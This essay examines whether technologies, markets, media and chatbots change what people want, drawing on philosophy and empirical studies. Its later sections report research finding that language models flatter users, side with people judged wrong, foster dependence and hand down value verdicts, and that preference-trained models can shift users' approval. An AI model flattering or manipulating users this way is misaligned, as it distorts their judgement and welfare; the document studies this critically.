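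Philip Nickel, Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel, who include the pill among their historical cases, argue that such accounts leave out the uncertainty a new device first creates. The device doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to change her moral views. An unmarried couple in 1965 might wonder whether a rule they had learned still applied once pregnancy was unlikely, and they could ask what the rule had been for. People may therefore change their views for reasons. The inquiry can still go badly, since people who are unsure may simply accept the answer that a manufacturer or a preacher offers them.

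Biotechnology might one day change human nature more directly. Some opponents say this would be wrong in itself, and others fear that people would lose their standard for judging what is good. Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, rejected both claims in a 2009 article on enhancement. He argues that human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, so altering it need not be bad. He adds that people already judge human nature by a conception of the good, which they could go on using.

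If a drug permanently removed the bias against outsiders that Machery discusses, most people would welcome it and could explain why without appealing to human nature. Buchanan's argument is convincing here because people can make the judgement before anyone takes the drug. It is less convincing for a drug that also changed people's conception of the good. If those who took it became indifferent to friendship and were glad of it, their gladness would be no better evidence for taking the drug than the vampires' recommendation is for becoming a vampire.

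### Needs and corrected errors

Len Doyal and Ian Gough, in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), offer a standard that doesn't require a complete account of human nature. They argue that people need physical health and autonomy to avoid serious harm, which they define as being unable to take part in the life of their society, whatever society that is. Autonomy is the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. At its fullest, it includes being able to criticise the rules of one's own society and try to change them.

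Doyal and Gough separate basic needs from the particular things that meet them. A farmer and an office worker both need to take part in social life, but only the office worker may need a telephone to do it. Technology can therefore make new things necessary without creating new basic needs. Doyal and Gough also list more specific requirements that they think hold in every society, such as clean water, economic security, and safe birth control and childbearing. On their account, the pill was a gain where it gave women safer control over pregnancy and a loss where it damaged their health. We can judge this without settling which sexual morality is right.

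Like Nussbaum's capabilities, these needs are little help in ranking the wants of people who already have enough. The theory gives grounds for criticising the woman's online game only if it starts to make her lose sleep or her job.

Charles Taylor's account of practical reasoning, in *Sources of the Self* (1989) and later essays, can apply more widely. Taylor thinks people seldom prove a moral view from premises that everyone must accept. More often they show that moving from one view to another is a gain, because it removes a confusion or takes account of something the earlier view overlooked. Someone who held the earlier view should be able to recognise the mistake, and returning to that view should not correct a comparable mistake in the later one.

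A medical school dean in 1955 might turn women away because he believes they lose interest in medicine when they marry, and he wants the places to go to people who will use them. Once women can postpone having children, many stay in the profession, which shows that pregnancy had been ending careers they wanted to continue. The dean was wrong by his own standard, so he can agree that the change in attitude towards women's ambitions is a gain by Taylor's test without adopting the outlook of 1975.

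The test gives a different result for a woman in 1955 who opposes sex outside marriage because she believes God forbids it. The pill doesn't show that her belief is mistaken. Her grandchildren may not share it, and may be glad they don't, but under Taylor's test they can't call the change progress unless they can point to an error that she could acknowledge.

This makes the test harder to satisfy than von Weizsäcker's chain of improvements, in which a person only has to welcome each step. The woman with the game might have avoided her friends because she thought they found her dull. If she then learns that they miss her, her renewed wish to see them corrects a mistake. Merely getting used to the game doesn't correct one, however much she enjoys it.

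Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, takes up the same question about ethics as a whole. He describes how altruism might have spread from offspring to other kin and then to unrelated members of a group, and asks whether the later history of ethics was progress or only change. He suggests that ethics began as a way of dealing with failures of altruism, and so can improve by dealing with them better. That standard applies fairly well to cruelty and cheating, but it is less useful for judging a choice between the piano and the guitar. Taylor's standard has the same limitation, because someone who moves from one instrument to the other may have made no mistake.

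Taylor's test also requires someone who can still argue for the earlier view. A company that persuades its customers to stop caring about privacy can tell them they were confused before. To check that claim, one would have to ask people who still care about privacy, and give them the facts and the time to answer.

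## Field studies of how work, markets and media change wants

The contraceptive pill spread while women were also gaining university places, new kinds of jobs and new legal rights, so its history can't show how much the pill itself changed what people valued. Social scientists try to isolate the effect of one such influence by comparing people whose work, markets or media differ for reasons other than their own tastes.

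### Telling new wants from new circumstances

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed the evidence then available from economics, psychology and anthropology. He names five ways in which markets and other economic institutions may affect preferences:

- They frame choices. A person may feel entitled to a service that her taxes pay for, but compare it with other purchases if a company sells it to her.
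- They affect whether people act for an outside reward, such as pay, or from a wish to feel competent and in control.
- They influence which norms spread. Traders who will meet again have more reason to be honest than strangers who won't.
- They give people tasks, and people apply what they learn from these tasks in the rest of their lives.
- They change how children acquire values, for example when schools take over teaching that families used to do.

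Bowles warns that little of the evidence for these effects would convince a confirmed sceptic, partly because institutions also change what people can do and what they gain or lose by doing it. People may therefore act differently even if their wants haven't changed. Bowles counts a preference as changed only if the new preference also explains what people do in situations unlike the one that produced it. A salesman who competes hard for a bonus may care only about the bonus. If he also competes hard when he plays cards with his children, he has probably come to want to win for its own sake.

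Suppose the women in a village begin to have two children each instead of four. They may want fewer children. Or they may want as many surviving children as before, but have learned that most babies now live. School fees may have risen, or a clinic may have started to supply contraceptives. Only the first explanation is a change in preference, and researchers can't distinguish it from a change in beliefs, prices or opportunities just by counting births.

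Some experiments that Bowles describes test for effects that carry over from one situation to another. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five play a game in which each player could contribute to a common fund. For some groups, they changed the rules so that contributing was also the selfish choice. Then everyone played under the ordinary rules, which reward people for holding back. Among groups that could discuss the game beforehand, those who had played under the changed rules now gave less than those who had not, apparently because they'd had less practice in thinking about fairness. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect outlasted the session.

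Studies of real jobs cover longer periods. Melvin Kohn and his collaborators found that men in Japan, Poland and the United States who made their own decisions at work also valued self-direction in their leisure and in their children. When Kohn's group followed men over time, they found that work affected men's values and that values affected the work men did. Robert Karasek studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. In eight of the nine groups he examined, workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics. This fits Gintis's view that jobs shape tastes, but people who watch more television after a duller day may do so because they are tired, not because they like it more.

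### Bargaining in fifteen societies

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, compared societies by having their members play the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money and knew this about each other, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would take it.

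The researchers ran the game with 564 pairs in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided a sum worth at least a day's wages. The average offer among university students is usually 40 to 45 per cent, but in these societies it ranged from 26 to 58 per cent. The Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, made some of the lowest offers, and their responders refused only one, although more than three-quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent. The whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, offered more than half on average.

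To explain the differences, the team ranked each society by how much its economy depends on cooperation beyond the family (C) and by an index that combines market trade, settlement size and political complexity (M). The best-fitting equation was roughly:

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021*C* + 0.012*M*

The equation predicts an offer of 34 per cent for the Machiguenga, who score 1 and 4.5, and 52 per cent for Lamalera, which scores 7 and 9. It puts the two societies in the right order but understates the gap between them. Across all the societies, the two rankings account for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers.

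The rankings are the weakest part of the study. The field researchers produced them by standing in a line and changing places until each agreed with the people on either side about whose society ranked higher. Henrich and colleagues call the results subjective and say they can't tell which way the causation runs, since people who already deal fairly with strangers may find it easier to trade. Within a society, those who worked for wages or grew crops for sale mostly offered no more than their neighbours did. If markets teach fairness, they seem to do so through norms shared by the whole community. Bowles reports a similar pattern from Robert Edgerton's research, in which farmers in mainly herding tribes valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming ones.

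Someone may offer half because they like fairness, or because they believe the other player will refuse anything less. To separate the two, the researchers had people in three of the societies play a version in which the responder can't refuse. Average gifts were 31, 20 and 32 per cent of the money, which is 60 to 86 per cent of what proposers in the same societies offered when the responder could refuse. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain less than half of those original offers.

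Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, seems to find that markets have the opposite effect. In his laboratory experiment, anonymity and market competition each made people less concerned for others. Both results could be right, because an anonymous market may make someone less generous in the short term even if a community that has lived by trade for generations may develop rules for treating strangers fairly.

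### Fishing alone and fishing together

In north-eastern Brazil, fishermen on a lake work alone in small boats, while those on the coast about 50 kilometres away need several men to handle their heavy nets. Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013), in *Rise and fall of competitiveness in individualistic and collectivistic societies*, used this difference to test whether work makes people competitive. The men in both places had similar schooling and incomes, and the researchers found nobody who had moved from one kind of fishing to the other.

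Researchers asked 289 fishermen to throw a tennis ball ten times at a bucket three metres away. Before throwing, each man chose either to earn one unit of money per hit or to compete with an unknown opponent, which paid three units per hit if he won and nothing if he lost. Ignoring ties, a man with an even chance of winning could expect to earn 50 per cent more by competing. Even so, 45.6 per cent of the lake fishermen and 27.6 per cent of the sea fishermen chose to compete.

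New fishermen at the lake and at the sea were about equally likely to compete. Among men who had fished for at least twenty years, 54.4 per cent competed at the lake and 21.3 per cent at the sea. Women who didn't fish competed at almost the same rate in both places, about 15 per cent, so the difference probably doesn't come from lake or coastal life in general. When the contest was between pairs of men instead of individuals, lake and sea fishermen were equally keen to compete.

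These results pass Bowles's test fairly well, because throwing balls at a bucket has nothing to do with fishing. The main weakness is that the researchers compared newer and older fishermen at one time rather than following the same men for twenty years. Competitive men might also stay longer on the lake, although the data on men who had left or given up fishing don't suggest this. A man may also compete because he expects to win. The researchers accounted for how well each man threw, but some men misjudge their own aim.

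If working on the lake does make men want to compete, that isn't obviously an improvement. Lake fishermen who chose to compete earned about 300 reais a month, against 213 for those who did not, while at the sea there was little difference. In *Ode to the Sea*, a companion study, Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List (2016) found that the sea fishermen trusted one another more, cooperated more, and coordinated better as a group. Each kind of work seems to encourage the wants that are useful in it, rivalry at the lake and teamwork at the sea, so a man can't use his success in either job to judge which would make him a better person.

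### The plough, rice and wheat

Some ways of working may affect people long after they stop doing the work. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that ploughing had shaped ideas about women. Guiding a plough and its animals takes a strong upper body and is hard to combine with watching children, so in societies that used ploughs men tended to work in the fields and women at home, and people came to think of this division as natural. Women did more of the field work where farmers used hoes and digging sticks.

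In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) compared women's roles in countries with different histories of plough use. They estimated the share of each country's population whose ancestors used the plough by matching old records of which ethnic groups had used it to maps of where people now speak 7,612 languages. Women's participation in the workforce, which averaged 51 per cent worldwide, was about 15 percentage points lower in a country where everyone had such ancestors than in a similar country where nobody did. The share of firms with a woman among the owners was about 16 points lower, but women's share of seats in parliament did not clearly differ.

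These effects are large, but most of the variation between countries has other causes. Alesina and colleagues, quoted in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024), calculate that the plough accounts for 6 per cent of the variation in women's workforce participation and 11 per cent of the variation in their ownership of firms.

Societies that already kept women at home may have taken up the plough more readily. The researchers tested this explanation by comparing land suited to different crops. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, and views about women can't have determined which of these crops would grow. Groups whose ancestors lived on land suited to wheat, barley and rye have less equal gender norms today. This is good evidence against the reverse explanation, although the land might have influenced those norms in some way other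 than through the plough. The study allows for differences in climate, soil and slope, but it can't account for every difference in the land.

A woman may also stay out of the workforce because of laws or a lack of jobs, whatever she wants. The researchers therefore studied immigrants' children who had grown up in Europe and the United States, where those from different backgrounds faced the same laws and employers. Children whose families came from plough-using cultures still held less equal views of women and men, and the women among them worked less. This suggests that people carry attitudes with them, although some of the women may have worked less because their parents disapproved, not because they wanted to.

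Bowles offers a model of how an attitude can outlast the conditions that favoured it. People copy an attitude partly because it benefits those who hold it and partly because it is common. Let *p* be the share of people with attitude *x*, and let *bx* and *by* be the benefits of *x* and of its rival *y*. The rate at which *x* reproduces itself is:

*rx* = 1 + *ασ*(*p* − *k*) + (1 − *α*)(*bx* − *by*)

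*α* is the weight people give to conformity, *σ* is the strength of its pull, and *k* is the share above which being common is an advantage. Suppose *α* and *k* are both one half, *σ* is 1, and *y* has become more beneficial than *x* by 0.3. If 90 per cent of people hold *x*, then *rx* = 1 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 1.05, while the rate for *y* is 0.95. So *x* keeps spreading even though it serves people worse, and it would start to die out only if something reduced its share to below 80 per cent. A want's being common is therefore weak evidence that it benefits the people who have it.

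Farming may also change attitudes more quickly. Rice paddies need much more labour than wheat fields, and neighbours have to share irrigation, so some researchers think rice made southern China more collectivistic than the wheat-growing north. *What happened when China randomly assigned people to farm rice or wheat* describes a rare natural experiment on two state farms that began in the 1950s. The government assigned people almost at random to the rice farm or the wheat farm, and the farms were otherwise nearly identical. Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, found that the rice farmers were less individualistic than the wheat farmers, showed more loyalty to friends over strangers, and were more inclined to think in terms of relationships.

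The main weakness is that the study compared only two farms. Testing more people on each would measure the difference between the farms more precisely, but would not show that the crop caused it, since one farm might have had a kinder manager or a worse famine. Talhelm told PsyPost that South Asia, West Africa and the Caribbean also grow rice, so researchers could look for the same pattern there. The findings also aren't only about wants, since a style of thinking isn't a desire, and someone may favour friends because he expects to need their help at the next harvest. Even the loyalty is hard to rank, because a stranger who loses a job to the manager's friend would call it nepotism.

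### How much advertising adds

Galbraith attributed the dependence effect to advertising and emulation, but he had little evidence of how large either influence was. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged goods in the United States. They compared sales in neighbouring counties that were in different television markets and so received different amounts of advertising. For the median brand, doubling the number of advertisements raised sales by only about 1 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the brands would have lost money on a little extra advertising.

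This is strong evidence against the idea that big firms manage demand for their own products, at least in supermarkets. It also weakens the reply that rival campaigns cancel out between brands but increase total demand. An advertisement that barely sells more of its own cola can raise total cola drinking by much only if it also sells competitors' brands, or if its effects build up too slowly for the study to detect. Both are possible. The study compared a little more advertising with a little less, mostly for familiar brands whose customers had seen advertisements all their lives, so it can't show what people would want in a country that had never had advertising.

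Sales figures also do not show what the advertisements changed. A shopper may buy a soap because she has come to want it, because she believes it is gentler, or because she learned of a discount from the advertisement.

Emulation may shape wants more than advertising does. Bowles cites studies of food, soap and films in which personal contact was considerably more effective than advertising at getting people to change brands. He compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which people pick up from friends and rivals more than from radio announcers. Galbraith may therefore have been right that a rich society produces many of its own wants, but he probably overstated the role of advertisers.

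### Television and the size of families

Television programmes may influence people more than the advertisements between them. In Brazil, the Globo network reached different districts at different times from the 1960s onwards, and its evening soap operas were very popular. Most of their leading women had one child or none, at a time when large families were common. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea, 2012) used census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare births in districts with and without the signal. Women who could receive Globo were about 5 per cent less likely to give birth in a given year, and the effect was largest among poorer women. Parents in those districts were also more likely to name babies after characters, which suggests that the stories themselves influenced viewers.

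The main worry is that the network may have reached places that were already changing for other reasons. Even if it caused the fall in births, it may have made women want smaller families, or its plots may have changed their beliefs about how well small families could live.

In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used interviews about people's attitudes from 180 Indian villages, 21 of which got cable television between 2001 and 2003. After cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children. But the villages that got cable were not chosen at random, and women who watched urban dramas may have learned which answers sound modern. Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones reanalysed the data and argued that it supported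 weaker conclusions about women's empowerment. Jensen and Oster defended their findings in a reply.

Even if Jensen and Oster are entirely right about the effects of cable television, their statistics don't show whether the change was progress or decline. Their method would have worked just as well if the programmes had made wife-beating more acceptable. Alesina and colleagues say explicitly, in their study of the plough, that Boserup's hypothesis is not a claim about whether women are better or worse off under either kind of farming.

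Most people will still call the change in attitudes to beating an improvement, with good reason. Beatings injure women and frighten them out of making their own choices, which damages their health and autonomy, and Doyal and Gough count both as needs in any society. A woman who accepted beatings because she thought every marriage involved them can also recognise that she was mistaken. These reasons hold whether the new attitude came from a soap opera, a schoolteacher or a neighbour.

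The wish for fewer children is harder to judge. If a woman had always wanted two and television gave her the confidence to refuse a third pregnancy, she is better off by both her old standard and her new one. But another woman might have been happy with four children, and now wants one because the heroines she admires have one. Researchers could interview her before and after the signal arrives to learn how her wishes changed, and could find out whether smaller families left women like her healthier, richer or lonelier. To say which wish was better, they would still have to decide how much a large family is worth compared with the other things she could do with her life. Bowles thinks economists have to face such questions once they accept that institutions shape preferences, and he notes how reluctant liberal thinkers have been to rank some ends above others.

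## What platforms and chatbots do to users' wants

Globo broadcast the same soap operas to every household it reached. A social media feed shows each user different posts, and a chatbot produces each reply for one person. The companies that run these systems also record how people respond, so they know in great detail what people use. It is harder to tell whether people enjoy it or approve of wanting it.

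*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses psychologists' distinction between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette he no longer enjoys. He may also wish he didn't crave it, so endorsement is distinct from both liking and wanting.

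### Using social media more than planned

Many people say they spend too long on their phones, but they may not mean it very seriously. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested such claims in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Economists call a product addictive if it is habit-forming, meaning that using it now increases later use, and if people use it more than they planned.

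The researchers measured habit by offering some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and blocked an app once its time ran out. Without being paid to, 89 per cent set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants would pay $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three more weeks. People who would pay to limit their own phone use evidently don't endorse all of that use.

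In a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that participants would use social media 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes a day less, if they had no self-control problems. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day to use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

The estimate gives priority to what a person wants when she sets a limit on Monday over her wish to keep scrolling on Tuesday. That seems reasonable when she is willing to pay for the limit, but her plan can also be mistaken, because she may not have foreseen how much she would want to hear from her friends on Tuesday. The researchers also helped people set limits that matched their stated ideal, and they think the feature would have had less effect without this help.

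A habit is not necessarily bad, since it may come from learning to use something well, as with Stigler and Becker's music lover. But their defence of the far-sighted heroin user applies poorly here, because Allcott and colleagues found that people gave little thought to habit formation and were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

Cutting back made people only slightly better off. Among those who received payments, well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 9% of the typical spread in people's answers. The effect of the time limits was smaller and could have been due to chance. People reported better concentration, but neither group showed a clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use.

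People can also overuse something and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, but they cite estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion to its users.

The experiment is good evidence of habit and failures of self-control, but it doesn't show whether the apps gave people new wants. It measured how long people used the apps, not what they gained from them. A participant who took up the guitar after watching lessons on YouTube, and was glad of it for years, could have the same screen time as one who watched clips she soon forgot.

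### Products people use but wish did not exist

Economists usually estimate a platform's value by asking what a user would lose by leaving while everyone else stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, also asked what that user would lose or gain if the others left too.

Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students at their university deactivate together. They said they would later draw a price at random and make the offer only to students whose answers suggested they would accept it. A student who misstated her price therefore risked missing a deal she wanted.

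Users gave these average values for four weeks of access. A minus sign means that they would pay to lose it.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Other students keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| Some other students leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call a product a "product market trap" when people would prefer that it did not exist but feel pressure to use it because others do.

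These figures express the circularity problem in dollars. If we set the welfare of a student with the average values for TikTok at $0 when nobody around her uses it, her welfare falls to −$79 when everyone else uses it and she doesn't. Joining them raises it by $55, to −$24. She is then $24 worse off than if her university had never had TikTok, even though the company could truthfully say that she values her account at $55.

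She may not have acquired any new want. When the researchers asked users who wished for a collective deactivation why they kept using the platform, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Such a student probably always wanted to know what her friends were talking about, and TikTok has changed what she must do to find out. By Bowles's test, her circumstances have changed rather than her preferences. Her continued use also isn't a failure of self-control, so a time limit on her own phone could make her worse off, whereas she would gain if everyone stopped together.

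Many users are not in this trap. Only 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on keeping it at their university. The average is still below zero because those who wanted it gone felt more strongly than those who did not. The answers also depend on the question. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on keeping it for the four weeks, only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. A shared month's break may appeal to someone who would hate to lose the platform for good. Still, only 5 per cent of students wished that a maps app did not exist, so they weren't simply complaining about technology.

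### What users click on and what they ask to see

In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply to them, share them or linger over them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with what 806 American users said they wanted. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They then mixed the tweets together and asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

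Overall, people rated the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose slightly higher than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list's. The political tweets the algorithm chose were also much angrier, and Twitter's tests had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer. A user who stops to read an insult may therefore lead the system to show her more insults, even though she would say she didn't want them if asked.

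One remedy would be to rank tweets by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues used this method to rerank the tweets they had collected, the result was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on her opponents remained about as common as before. Someone can sincerely want to see the other party mocked, and asking her what she wants will not reveal anything wrong with that want.

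The researchers also tried a version that favoured less hostile tweets when a user rated several equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. It is a sensible compromise, but it adds the designers' judgement that hostility is worth avoiding, which users had not asked for.

The comparison covers a single moment, so it can't show that the algorithm changed what anyone wanted. Readers felt worse about their political opponents just after reading the posts it chose, by 0.17 standard deviations, but that is a change in attitude and may not last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that followed people for up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between political camps. The algorithm also influences the chronological list, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

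### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks as they got used to a chatbot. The researchers made versions of the same language model warmer or cooler by adjusting its internal calculations, then randomly assigned each person a version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and lived experience, and behaved as if they were building a friendship, while the cooler ones were formal and distant.

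In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and liked the cool ones more than they had at first. Yet each week they felt sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions.

This could also happen in a good friendship, since old friends may be less exciting than new ones and harder to lose. But friends usually come to feel better understood, while here the feeling of being understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions.

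Liking and wanting moved in the same direction for most participants, but 23 per cent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A hedonist would count that as a change for the worse. The change resembles a mild form of the effect of Parfit's drug, which creates a strong desire but gives no pleasure.

Some of the 23 per cent would have shown this pattern by chance, because people's ratings vary from week to week, so the comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cool one, and for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of political conversations with a cool one. There is also some doubt about the measure of wanting. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad that something is ending without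 wanting much more of it.

Users of the warm versions became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, scoring 5.8 points higher than users of the cool ones. This is a better sign of a new want because the interest extends beyond the particular chatbot they had used, so it comes closer to passing Bowles's test. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no difference to their interest in AI companions a month later. Repeated contact therefore seems necessary to create the want, but a four-week trial can't show how long it lasts or whether people act on it.

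The warm versions briefly improved people's mood, but the benefit faded over the month. By the end, warmth had made no measurable difference to loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general well-being. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations also had little effect on most outcomes. People who had talked about their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had talked about politics, but they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit they could have had from other topics, rather than being harmed directly.

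The trial also had some encouraging results. About 14 per cent of participants liked their chatbot more over time without growing more attached to it, and a cool manner that people disliked at first became more appealing with use. A designer relying on first impressions would have chosen the wrong version for some of these users.

The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) already had AI partners, but most had not gone looking for a relationship with a chatbot. They said they became more invested because the companion was always available, asked little of them, and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. One said that real people required small talk and physical effort, whereas AI was "instant, immediate, and very easy".

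Many of them also felt ashamed, because they thought others looked down on people who date an AI. This doesn't prove that they reject their own want, since a woman may hide her AI partner from her friends and still think the relationship is good for her. Asking whether she would feel ashamed if nobody else minded would tell us more.

Such a companion may also change what people want from one another. If the man who disliked small talk becomes less willing to put up with it, he may lose friendships he would otherwise have valued. Kirk and colleagues found no such loss after four weeks of short conversations, but people with AI partners often talk to them for much longer, and their accounts can't show how they would have lived without the AI.

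### Flattery and who was in the right

Flattery can change what people do by changing what they believe about themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven language models and found that they approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer about half the time.

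The researchers then compared flattering answers with critical ones in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a quarrel from their own lives. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who got the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when people only imagined a quarrel.

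A friendlier tone made no difference to these effects, and neither did telling people the advice came from an AI. But a reader can't learn from an "AI" label that the system would probably have agreed with her opponent too.

The experiments mainly changed what participants believed. Someone who thinks she did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise, even if she cares about her friend as much as ever. The flattering answers may have encouraged this belief by mentioning the other person and his point of view less often. Because every participant saw either a flattering answer or a critical one, the experiments can't show how much the flattery raised people's confidence and how much the criticism lowered it. They also measured people's views immediately afterwards, so a participant may have apologised the next day.

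In a preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the flattering answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Some were probably making the same kind of mistake as Railton's traveller, who craved milk when he needed water. They wanted good advice and mistook agreement for it, so they might stop using the chatbot if they learned how readily it agreed with everyone. Others may simply enjoy praise, and information alone would not change that.

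Higher ratings don't always lead to more use. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks with one of four versions of a chatbot. They rated the most objective version lower for respect than the most flattering one, with averages of 3.66 and 4.47, and were less satisfied with the objective version. But they exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others, roughly three or four per discussion. The ordinary version, which the researchers had not told to flatter, scored about as well as the flattering ones. This could mean that people don't need extra praise, or that the ordinary version already gave enough.

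### Handing value judgements to a chatbot

These experiments gave people flattery whether or not they had asked for it. To see what users seek for themselves, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. The team used AI models to sort the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages.

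Researchers have looked for chatbot conversations that might distort a user's beliefs about reality, her value judgements or her actions. They define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. Kanwal and Tran similarly separate short-term wants from goals, identity and values. Screen-time data mostly concern short-term wants, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether she is a good person may be letting it shape her values.

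Only between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations carried a severe risk of distorting value judgements, but about 8 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind of distortion. In a typical case, a user repeatedly asked whether she was wrong or whether her partner was manipulating her. The chatbot called him toxic or told her to leave, without asking what she thought love or commitment required. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

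People who ask a chatbot for a verdict may still be using their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues point out that people reasonably defer to doctors, and that a user may ask for a chatbot's opinion to test her own. They therefore treated these conversations as risky rather than harmful, and looked separately for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of harm to users' beliefs in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and to their actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users, for example, sent messages the chatbot had written and then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a chatbot had demonstrably distorted someone's value judgements.

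This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method detects regret only if users express it in the same conversation. A woman who broke up with her partner on a chatbot's advice might regret it a year later without telling the chatbot. Or the conversations might have changed her idea of what a partner owes her, so that she is glad she left, though a good friend's advice could have had the same effect. Sharma and colleagues' standard is whether her judgements are true to her values, and one week of transcripts can't show what those values were before she started asking the chatbot for advice.

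In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, users approved of those with at least a moderate risk of distortion more often than average. Risky conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who send in ratings may have changed. The approval might mean that people like flattery, or that many of them truly want someone else to decide. To tell which, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and ask them, away from the chatbot, whether they still stood by the judgements they had accepted.

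## AI systems that learn preferences they can also change

Chatbot users sometimes give favourable ratings to conversations that risk distorting their judgement, and developers can use those ratings to train the next version. The new version may then influence the same people whose ratings shaped it. If its replies change what they approve of, its ratings can rise even when it has become worse by their original standards.

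### Learning wants from choices

It is hard to write a formula for a good reply, so developers usually show people two replies to the same question and ask which is better. From many such choices they estimate a reward function, which gives each reply a numerical score, *r*. They commonly assume that the chance of someone choosing reply A over reply B depends on the difference between the scores:

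P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two chatbot replies have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. If one scores a point higher, they should choose it about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to give replies that score highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A video platform can do something similar with clicks or viewing time.

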